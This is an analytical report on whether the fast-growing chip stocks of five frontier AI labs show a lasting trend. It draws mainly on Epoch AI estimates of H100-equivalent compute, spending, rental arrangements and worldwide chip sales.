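# Do the Growing GPU Stocks of Leading AI Developers Show a Lasting Trend in AI Compute?

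## What a growing stock of AI chips can and cannot show

AI chips are processors specialized for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence models. Developers need them to build and run models, and the frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, have been adding chips very fast. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, tracks five of these labs: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

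This growth could be the start of a trend that lasts for years or a burst of buying that ends soon, or it could continue at a slower pace. The size of the labs' chip fleets does not show which will happen, mostly for reasons of arithmetic.

### What the chips do and how to count them

The most common AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others designed to draw images for games. Drawing an image and running a neural network both require many small calculations at once, and in AI most of these go into multiplying large grids of numbers. Since 2017, Nvidia's data center chips have included dedicated circuits for this. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the first version multiplied two four-by-four grids and added a third, which comes to 64 multiply-and-add steps in one tick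 of the chip's clock. Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs Trainium.

A lab spends its computing power, or compute, on research experiments, on training the models it will release, and on inference, which means running finished models to answer users or do tasks. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about equally between inference and research and training. In 2024, research and training took a larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than final training runs. The split affects whether labs can keep buying chips, because inference can cover its own costs through revenue, while research depends on the patience of investors or a parent company. Either source of money could run out while the other continued. Chips and computing time make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies with available breakdowns, according to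 Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

Epoch AI measures chip stocks in H100-equivalents (H100e) because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. The unit is based on the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert a stock of chips, Epoch AI divides the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. The H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Amazon's Trainium2 reaches 1,299 trillion, so a million of them count as about 660,000 H100e. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100e.

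These figures come from specification sheets, and the H100e count leaves out memory size, memory bandwidth, and the speed of connections between chips. All three affect performance because a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and large models run across many chips that must exchange results. *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 80 gigabytes of memory, read at 3.35 terabytes per second, and a rate of 450 gigabytes per second for passing data to seven neighboring chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. A newer chip with twice the H100's peak speed may therefore do less than twice the work.

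H100e figures can understate growth as well as exaggerate it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports a newer index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. On that index, capacity for agentic inference (models carrying out long tasks) grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit compute. Useful output also depends on how an operator arranges the chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes an Nvidia design that raises output without changing peak speed by having some chips handle the memory-heavy phase of inference and others the calculation-heavy phase.

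The H100e count omits utilization, its most serious omission for judging a possible burst. An idle chip adds as much to the count as a busy one, so the count could keep rising while a glut built up. The count is also subject to estimation error. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database span a factor of roughly two. Growth rates are somewhat more reliable than totals, because an error that stays the same from year to year cancels out of them.

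### Whose chips, and which of them are running

The chips in a lab's "GPU stockpile" are mostly rented and in use, rather than bought and held in reserve. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google, by contrast, owns chips on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it held around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, so adding Google's chips to Anthropic's would count some of them twice.

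Renting also lets one lab's fleet grow without any new chips being made. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, about 300,000 H100e. This is a large addition to Anthropic's fleet, but it doesn't increase the world's total. For a time, the labs as a group can also outgrow the world's chip production by taking over capacity from other users. Figures for individual labs therefore need to be checked against worldwide sales.

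Some of the chips that have been sold are also not yet running. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it reported that installation took weeks. But Nvidia may book a sale before the cloud company has received the hardware, and chips sit in warehouses when the grid cannot supply enough power to run them. If buying stopped tomorrow, the number of working chips would probably keep rising for a quarter or two as companies installed earlier deliveries.

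### Three hypotheses, one rising stock

Two quantities need to stay apart here. The stock is all the compute that a company or the world has at a given date. Additions are the new compute it buys or rents in a given period. The three hypotheses concern additions:

- *Burst:* additions jump, then fall back within a year or two.
- *Slowing growth:* additions stay high or keep rising, but at a clearly lower yearly rate than before.
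- *Sustained growth:* additions keep multiplying at roughly their recent yearly rate for several more years.

Suppose a buyer starts with nothing and never discards a chip. The table follows four patterns of buying, in arbitrary units of compute.

| Pattern | Additions in years 1, 2 and 3 | Stock at the end of each year | Additions in year 3 compared with year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat buying | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 200, 300 | the same |
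| Burst | 100, 300, 50 | 100, 400, 450 | one-sixth |
| Slowing growth | 100, 300, 450 | 100, 400, 850 | 1.5 times |
| Sustained growth | 100, 300, 900 | 100, 400, 1,300 | 3 times |

The stock rises every year in every row. By the end of year 2 it has quadrupled under all three hypotheses, so an observer at that point cannot tell from the stock which hypothesis is correct. A year later, the stock is larger under the burst than under flat buying, even though buying in the burst case has collapsed. The last column, the growth of additions, distinguishes the rows.

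Actual growth rates make the problem worse. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide additions per quarter have multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in the surge of 2023. When additions have grown at 2.5 times a year for some time, the latest year's additions make up 60% of the whole stock (1 minus 1/2.5). If additions then stopped growing, the stock would still rise by 60% the next year. If they fell by half, it would still rise by 30% and reach a new record.

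Old chips complicate this a little because operators eventually retire them, so the stock grows only by additions minus retirements. Shine's *AI’s US$400b problem*, an AFP report from December 2025, quotes critics who say AI chips realistically last two or three years, and cites a Meta study with an annual failure rate of 9%. Nvidia argues that they last longer. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), tests Nvidia's position against rental prices. If old chips were in strong demand, their rents would hold up, but the H100's rent had fallen from over $8 an hour at its peak to $2.10 in December 2025. That is decent evidence that the chips lost value, though rents for AI chips have risen by about 30% in 2026, and an owner may keep a cheap chip running for years.

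Some owners do keep old chips in use. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has collected examples, including one from February 2026, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Companies that own old chips have reasons to stress such cases. Epoch AI provides a more neutral measure, which is how long labs kept using a chip design to train models that were among the ten largest of their time. Five designs since Nvidia's V100 had already dropped out of such training, at a median of 3.9 years after release and a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Chips no longer used for frontier training can still run inference, so these figures are closer to minimum working lives.

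The dispute hardly affects today's totals. With additions growing 2.5 times a year, chips more than three years old would make up about 6% of the stock even if none had been retired. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips because it thinks their effect is probably small.

Once purchases stop growing, retirements can shrink the stock or hold it flat. If the buyer in the table's burst example continues to buy 50 chips a year and retires each chip after three years, the stock falls from 450 in year 3 to 400 in year 4 and 150 in year 5. If the buyer instead purchases 100 chips every year, the stock stops growing at 300, because each new chip then replaces an old one.

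### Spending and price-performance

Compute bought equals dollars spent times compute per dollar, so the growth rates multiply:

growth of compute bought = growth of spending × growth of price-performance

A buyer who spends 1.7 times as much and gets 1.3 times the compute per dollar ends up with about 2.2 times the compute. Those inputs are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending at the largest cloud and internet companies grows about 70% a year and that chips' cost-effectiveness improves about 30% a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers a separate data set of 500 machines from 2019 to 2025. Their computing performance doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5 times a year, while hardware cost doubled every year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a similar improvement in compute per dollar, about 1.26 times a year.

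A flat budget therefore buys about 30% more compute each year, and a buyer could cut spending by almost a quarter and still receive as much as the year before. So a drop in dollar sales does not prove that additions of compute have dropped. But if price-performance improves 1.3 times a year, spending on chips must nearly double every year for additions to keep growing 2.5 times a year.

The identity counts only spending on chips, whereas companies' reported capital expenditure also covers servers, buildings and power equipment, and may grow at a different rate. Price-performance depends on which chips people buy as well as on technical progress. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites an estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000 and has two-thirds of the peak speed of an H100, which sells for more than $20,000. A shift toward in-house chips would therefore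 raise compute per dollar even without technical progress. For a lab that rents chips, the relevant price is the rent, and when rents rise, its compute grows more slowly than its spending.

The 1.3-fold improvement in chips may not continue. Part of the past improvement came from reducing the precision of their arithmetic from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little room to reduce it further.

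### What each hypothesis predicts

Chip sales are the most direct measure of additions to the stock, but they cover only past quarters. Contracts, rental prices and company finances can give earlier signs, and each hypothesis implies something different about them. A take-or-pay commitment, which the customer must pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity, is stronger evidence than an announced plan.

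| Evidence | Burst | Slowing growth | Sustained growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales, in H100e | Fall back within a year or two | Level off or rise, at well under 2.5 times a year | Keep multiplying by about 2.5 a year across several chip generations |
| Contracts | Customers cancel, delay or renegotiate, and few new orders follow | Firm orders run for years, with deliveries rising modestly | Firm orders for each coming year are a multiple of the last, with power secured |
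| Rental prices | Drop faster than better chips can explain, while capacity stands idle | Rise if supply is the limit, drift down if demand is | Hold up even though supply multiplies |
| Finances | Spending outruns revenue until lenders or investors pull back | Growth in chip spending falls toward growth in revenue and cash flow | Revenue and funding let chip spending nearly double each year |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. High chip rents are evidence against a present glut, but they are consistent with both slowing and sustained growth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* considers a future in which demand for long agentic tasks outgrows the supply of compute and raises the price of the best models. Additions to the chip stock could then slow despite booming demand, because factories and power stations could not keep up. Large orders are ambiguous too, since customers also place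 them shortly before a bust.

Even in sales data, a pause before a new chip looks like the start of a collapse for a quarter or two. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in additions has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. If additions kept falling for a year with Rubin on sale in volume, a lull would no longer explain the decline.

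## How many chips the leading AI developers use

The most detailed public estimates of the labs' chips come from Epoch AI's data set *AI Chip Users*, released on September 9, 2026. It counts the compute available to each lab, whether owned or rented. The latest count for all five labs is still for the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a listing from late November, gives no later update.

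| Lab | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 5.7 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 4.0 times |
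| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.0 times |

The sum of the central estimates rises from about 1.5 million H100e to 6.1 million in one year. The ranking is less certain than the growth, since DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

Labs rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates their chip stocks from electricity use, cloud bills and what it knows about particular data centers. It gives each uncertain input a range, repeatedly draws values from those ranges, and reports the median result and the range that contains 90% of the results. How reliable each row of the table is depends on its inputs, which differ greatly from lab to lab.

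### From gigawatts to chips at OpenAI

OpenAI is the only one of the five labs that has published its capacity year by year. It reported that its electrical power tripled during 2024, from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) to 0.6 GW, and put the figure for the end of 2025 at roughly 1.9 GW. To convert these figures into chips, Epoch AI works out how much power the computing equipment had, and then which chips were using it.

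Rounding makes the growth of OpenAI's power capacity less certain for 2024 than for 2025. The 2023 figure of 0.2 GW could stand for anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so capacity may have grown by a factor of anywhere from 2.2 to 4.3 in 2024. For 2025, the range is only 2.8 to 3.5.

OpenAI also did not say whether its gigawatts cover whole data centers or only IT power, the electricity used by computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on IT power, because companies in the industry usually quote that figure and because the other reading would give OpenAI a surprisingly low total of just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. In the remaining 10% of cases, the model divides OpenAI's figure by between 1.1 and 1.7 to remove the overheads. After also allowing for errors in OpenAI's own total, the model estimates 1,950 megawatts of IT power at the end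 of 2025, with an interval from 1,441 to 2,291.

The number of H100e that a megawatt can run depends on the mix of chips. OpenAI ran mostly on Nvidia chips through 2025, and it reportedly rents them on long contracts, so chips stay in its fleet for years. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold that year, excluding chips made for the Chinese market. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other IT equipment. A GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e. One megawatt can therefore run about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1,210 H100e if they are GB200s.

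Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, so the lag between sale and operation affects how many of them OpenAI had running a year later. Epoch AI allows for a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters. A longer lag means fewer Blackwells among the 2025 additions, and this uncertainty alone can move the total to between 0.83 and 1.16 times its central value. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025, which suggests a longer lag. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI received an average mix of Nvidia's output. This is harder to check, and a customer of OpenAI's size might get new chips early.

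OpenAI's estimated compute was about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The 4.5-fold increase in 2025 combines a 3.2-fold increase in power capacity with a 1.4-fold increase in compute per gigawatt. These totals probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add another quarter.

OpenAI's cloud spending provides a check on the power model. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. From these totals, Epoch AI estimated how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year, then divided by the hourly rent for the equivalent of one H100. This gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, within 6% of the power model. For the end of 2024 it gives 506,000, almost a third more than the power model, though with a wide interval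 of 297,000 to 773,000. Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI's disclosed power figures are for the end of the year, whereas yearly spending totals don't show how spending rose within the year.

Estimated additions depend heavily on the choice of model. A higher estimate of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2024 means that it added more in 2024 and less in 2025. The table gives OpenAI's additions on several bases, and each H100e calculation starts from 103,000 at the end of 2023.

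| Basis | Added in 2024 | Added in 2025 | Growth in additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power model, central estimates | 283,000 H100e | 1.36 million H100e | 4.8 times |
| Cloud spending, central estimates | 403,000 H100e | 1.13 million H100e | 2.8 times |
| Power model, top of the 2024 interval and bottom of the 2025 interval | 382,000 H100e | 766,000 H100e | 2.0 times |
| Disclosed power | 0.4 GW | 1.3 GW | 3.3 times |

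OpenAI's chip additions rose steeply in 2025 by every measure, and they doubled even under a pessimistic pairing of the estimates. The best single estimate is an almost fivefold increase, but the data would also fit an increase closer to threefold.

### Anthropic and a rival's memo

Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity in 2025 starts from 1.4 GW, a figure OpenAI gave in a memo to its investors. According to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), OpenAI was pitching its computing capacity to investors as its advantage over Anthropic, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. Epoch AI allows for this with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

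Anthropic almost certainly had less compute than OpenAI, which had raised about 50% more money in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not dispute the general picture. He said in February 2026 that Anthropic was "spending somewhat less than some of the other players", as quoted by the newsletter writer taekim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*.

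Anthropic uses Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2, so Nvidia's sales mix is not a usable proxy for its fleet. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 drew about half of the fleet's power. Trainium2 provides 754 H100e per megawatt and the other chips about 977. The average of 865 gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100e. The power split has a limited effect on this estimate, which would be 1.3 million if Trainium2's share were 20% and 1.11 million if it were 80%.

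Data centers provide some independent support. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic under Project Rainier held about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. A Mississippi site with about 200,000 H100e probably serves Anthropic too. Anthropic also rents many Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above 1 million is plausible.

Anthropic's cloud spending suggests that it had less compute than the published estimate. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which Epoch AI divides into $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference. The total is 42% of what OpenAI spent, though Anthropic's fleet supposedly had about 74% of the power of OpenAI's. If both companies had received the same compute per dollar and grown at the same pace during the year, Anthropic would have ended 2025 with about 730,000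 H100e, which is below the published interval. But Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's, and much of Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year. Either could explain much of the gap, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

Anthropic's 2024 figure is based only on spending. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2024 Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year on compute and paying $1.95 per H100e-hour. At that price, one H100e cost about $17,000 for the 8,760 hours in a year, so the budget covered 209,000 of them. Anthropic's 5.7-fold growth therefore compares a stock calculated from spending with one calculated from a rival's estimate of Anthropic's power. For OpenAI, the two methods give results that differ by almost a third for the same date. This makes 5.7 the least reliable of the growth figures for the three independent labs.

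### Why Google and Meta are so hard to count

For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is deciding which chips belong to the AI lab. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion data set, estimates what each parent company owns. Even these estimates are indirect, because Nvidia does not publish sales by customer. Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers account for around half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides this among companies using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the shares where they conflict with reported capital spending. For example, it raises Meta's share of Nvidia's data center sales from 11% to about 13% for 2025, because a constant 11% would have meant that Meta was spending a falling part of its capital budget on Nvidia chips during an AI spending boom.

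Epoch AI starts with Google's 3.73 million H100e of TPUs and 1.23 million H100e of Nvidia chips, and estimates that 69% of this fleet, or 3.42 million H100e, was running at the end of 2025. It divides the running fleet equally between Google's cloud business, which includes business customers' use of Google's Gemini models, and internal use. It then assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half, for a total of 1.58 million H100e, or 46% of the running fleet.

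Only the split between cloud and internal use comes from Google. The 35% and the 57% rely on a good deal of guesswork, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and DeepMind's overall share could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. There is little other evidence. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly shared AI research, an amount close to OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. But the line also includes legal, personnel and philanthropic costs, and it does not show how much went to chips.

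Meta's chips are similarly hard to divide, because the systems that choose posts and ads for its users are also large neural networks, and they earn Meta most of its money. Of the roughly 1.72 million H100e that Meta had running, Epoch AI allocates a little over half to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with a range of 33% to 80%. It then adds about 90,000 H100e of rented capacity, though Meta may have rented none, since it had only begun to sign large cloud deals in late 2025. The evidence for the split includes offhand podcast remarks by industry analysts, who thought that 50% to 60% of Meta's chips went to recommendations. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business.

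These weaknesses affect the growth rates even more than the totals. Epoch AI had no disclosed split at Google for 2024, so it applied DeepMind's 2025 share to that year with a wider range. Google's running fleet grew 3.6 times in 2025 and DeepMind's estimated compute grew 3.8 times, so nearly all of DeepMind's apparent growth reflects Google's. Much the same applies to Meta, whose running fleet tripled. The two rows are reasonable evidence that the parent companies were buying fast, but little evidence of how fast either lab was growing within them.

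SpaceXAI's compute is the easiest to count because most of it was in two data center complexes near Memphis. Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation and 30,000 Blackwells, and the running part of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s. Together they equal 554,000 H100e, based largely on statements by SpaceX, now a listed company. It is uncertain whether a second group of chips at Colossus 2 had started up by December 31, and how much compute the lab rented elsewhere. The total is 635,000 in the documentation and 615,000 in the launch announcement.

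### Owners and tenants

OpenAI mainly uses chips owned by Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic mainly uses chips owned by Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it added chips owned by SpaceX and CoreWeave. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only large independent developer that owned most of its compute, according to Epoch AI.

Anthropic's accounts show how much it relies on rented compute. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its compute bill for the same six months was around $9 billion. Ownership may become more common. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company intends to set up its own data centers, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of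 TPUs in 2026.

A company that buys chips pays when it adds them, while a company that rents pays every month for all the chips it uses, so its spending tracks its total stock rather than its additions. If a lab that rents its chips stopped expanding tomorrow, its bill next quarter would still be well above the bill a year earlier. Rising cloud costs at OpenAI and Anthropic, like rising chip counts, are therefore compatible with slowing expansion unless the increases themselves are growing.

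Renting also means that a lab's fleet could shrink while the world's stock did not, because the cloud company would still have the hardware and could look for another customer. A cutback would affect the chip makers later, through smaller orders from the cloud companies. OpenAI's renting is already large enough to matter to Nvidia's revenue. In its annual report, Nvidia wrote that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed meaningfully to its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers.

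### Compute spending in 2026

No one has published a chip count for all five labs in 2026, but spending figures are available through September. In November, Epoch AI researcher Josh You estimated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute spending was growing by a factor of about 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

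Anthropic reportedly spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, $6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third. Its spending rose by about $3 billion and then by almost $4 billion. If prices had been constant, this would mean Anthropic added more compute in the third quarter than in the second.

Prices were not constant, however. About $5 billion of the third-quarter total went to short-term compute, which cost considerably more than similar capacity under multiyear agreements, according to the company filing reported in TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes short-term compute as what Anthropic buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. Anthropic's stock of chips has therefore probably grown more slowly than its compute spending in 2026. These purchases also make it unlikely that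 the company has many idle chips, because a lab with spare capacity would have no reason to pay extra for more at short notice.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, about three times its 2025 bill. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple as a result, because newer chips provide more compute per dollar. These OpenAI figures are a budget and a projection, whereas Anthropic's quarterly figures cover money already spent.

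Anthropic's spending also seems to have exceeded expectations. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report from April that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion in 2026 on training and running their models. If OpenAI accounted for $50 billion of that, Anthropic expected to spend about $15 billion, but it had already spent close to $19 billion by the end of September.

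The only figures for capacity itself are forecasts and plans. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. It estimated that, with better chips, this would mean another year of roughly fourfold growth in H100e. In October, Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, put Anthropic's capacity at 5 GW for 2026, 9.5 GW for 2027 and more than 15 GW for 2028.

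Subtracting each year's total from the next shows that Anthropic plans to add 3.6 GW in 2026, 4.5 GW in 2027 and at least 5.5 GW in 2028. After the jump in 2026, its planned additions of power grow by only about a quarter a year. Better chips would make additions of compute grow faster. If each new gigawatt held 1.5 times as much compute as one added the year before, about the improvement at OpenAI in 2025, additions of compute would still not quite double each year. This looks more like slowing than sustained growth, although Anthropic has repeatedly signed for more capacity in 2026 and may do so again.

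### What a few year-ends can establish

OpenAI's figures give its chip stock at the end of three years, which is enough to calculate two years of additions and one growth rate between them. One growth rate cannot show a trend, because the three hypotheses differ only in what they predict for the year after additions jump.

For the other four labs, the documentation models only the ends of 2024 and 2025, so it gives additions for 2025 but not their growth rate. We can still set a minimum, because a lab's net additions in 2024 cannot have exceeded its total stock at the end of that year. Anthropic started 2025 with 209,000 H100e and gained about 980,000, so its 2025 additions were at least 4.7 times those of 2024. The same calculation gives minimums of 3.0 times for Meta's lab, 2.8 for DeepMind and 2.0 for SpaceXAI. These minimums depend on the central estimates, which are uncertain for Google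 and Meta, but they suggest that all five labs, including OpenAI, added far more in 2025 than in 2024. Constant yearly purchases are therefore a poor explanation for 2025. The 2026 data so far consist mostly of bills and budgets, so they do not yet show whether 2025 was the peak.

Capacity that moves between labs complicates these counts further. Anthropic began renting Colossus 1 in May 2026, in a deal that also covers part of Colossus 2 and costs $1.25 billion a month, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100e, equal to almost a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI had been using those chips since 2024 and early 2025, so adding up both labs' additions would count them twice, the second time as new in 2026.

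The transfer also inflates spending. At the full rate, the agreement costs $3.75 billion a quarter, more than a third of Anthropic's third-quarter bill. If the money paid for Colossus 1 alone, it would come to about $6 per H100e-hour, three times what Anthropic paid in 2024. The agreement also covers a share of Colossus 2, so the true price is lower, but Epoch AI suspects Anthropic is paying a large premium.

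SpaceXAI's computing capacity did not shrink when Colossus 1 went to Anthropic. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in the two complexes, of which around 1.1 million remained for its own lab. Much of Colossus 2 was new, so SpaceX's purchases did add to the world's stock. From October 2026 Google rents about another 280,000 H100e from SpaceX. If DeepMind gets them, they move from SpaceXAI's count to DeepMind's. If Google's cloud business rents them out, almost anyone could end up using them.

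Adding up the five labs' totals cancels out capacity that moves between them, but still counts capacity they take over from everyone else as growth. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If OpenAI had only kept its share, its fleet would have tripled too. The remaining factor of 1.5 came from increasing its share. A lab can keep increasing its share only until there is little capacity left to take over. After that, it can grow no faster than the supply of chips.

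## Worldwide chip sales: the surge of 2023 and the growth since

The world's supply of AI chips is easier to track than any one lab's, because the companies that sell most of the chips report their revenue every quarter. But they rarely say how many chips they sold, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of total compute.

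### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia reports its revenue from data center computing products. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, using remarks from Nvidia's earnings calls, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. In the fiscal quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips. At about $37,000 each, that is nearly 300,000 chips, each of which counts as 2.53 H100e. Two of that quarter's three months fell in 2024, so Epoch AI assigns about 200,000 of the chips to the last calendar quarter of 2024.

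The prices are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 or the similar H200 cost $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024, a range that partly reflects customers who buy complete servers and so pay Nvidia for more than the chip. Epoch AI's compute total also depends on how it divides revenue between chip generations. At 2025 prices, a billion dollars bought about 39,000 H100e as H100s or 68,000 as Blackwells, so assigning revenue to the wrong generation would make the total wrong even though Nvidia's revenue is known exactly.

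Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Measured in H100e, the model's total is about 7% below Huang's, which is close for an estimate based on revenue and press reports of prices.

The estimates for Google's TPUs are less direct. Google has its TPUs made through the chip company Broadcom, which earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. Epoch AI attributes around $12 billion of this to TPUs, then divides by a price per chip that it estimates from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For the TPUv7, the estimated price ranges from $9,800 to $14,700. Epoch AI also has to judge which TPU generations Broadcom was making in each quarter, largely from conversations with experts. Epoch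 AI's *Changelog* records that a revision in January 2026 raised the estimated compute of all TPUs by 36% but the estimated number of chips by only 5%, mainly because Epoch AI now assumed a faster switch to more powerful TPUs.

Epoch AI made a larger mistake with Amazon. It had inferred from data centers that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, and cut this to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed the number. The difference of 1.1 million chips equals about 740,000 H100e, less than 4% of all compute sold by the end of 2025. A large error about a smaller supplier therefore has little effect on the world total, though an error of the same proportion about Nvidia would change it substantially.

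The way sales are dated also makes a turning point harder to find. Companies' fiscal quarters often don't match the calendar, and some figures cover half a year or more, so Epoch AI spreads sales evenly over each reporting period. A sudden fall in sales would look more gradual in the data than it was, and part of it could appear in the wrong quarter.

### One surge and three growth rates

Epoch AI published an estimate in October 2026 that quarterly chip sales grew at a sixfold yearly rate in 2023 and have grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since then. Sales double in less than five months at the first rate and every nine months at the second.

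In January 2026, Epoch AI had published a higher rate of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 and a doubling time of seven months. It had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales since 2022, which assumes a constant growth rate, but the actual rate varied a great deal. Quarterly sales rose from about 71,000 H100e in spring 2022 to 91,000 at the end of that year. By the end of 2023 they had reached 534,000, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. The 3.3 is therefore an average over one slow year, two fast ones and one that was much faster still. The interval covers only the uncertainty in that average, so a rate of 2.5 can fall outside it without contradicting the estimate.

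The quarterly estimates published with the January figure show how much the growth rate depends on the starting quarter. The table gives the yearly growth in compute sold from various quarters to the third quarter of 2025, calculated using only the first and last quarter of each period.

| Starting quarter | All designers covered | Nvidia and Google only |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 3.9 times a year | 3.6 times a year |
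| Third quarter of 2023 | 3.1 times a year | 2.8 times a year |
| First quarter of 2024 | 2.6 times a year | 2.8 times a year |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2.9 times a year | 3.1 times a year |

Measured from just before the surge, growth is a factor of nearly 4 a year, compared with 2.6 when measured from just after it. Most of the drop from 3.3 to 2.5 therefore comes from leaving out 2023, and only a little can reflect weaker sales in 2026.

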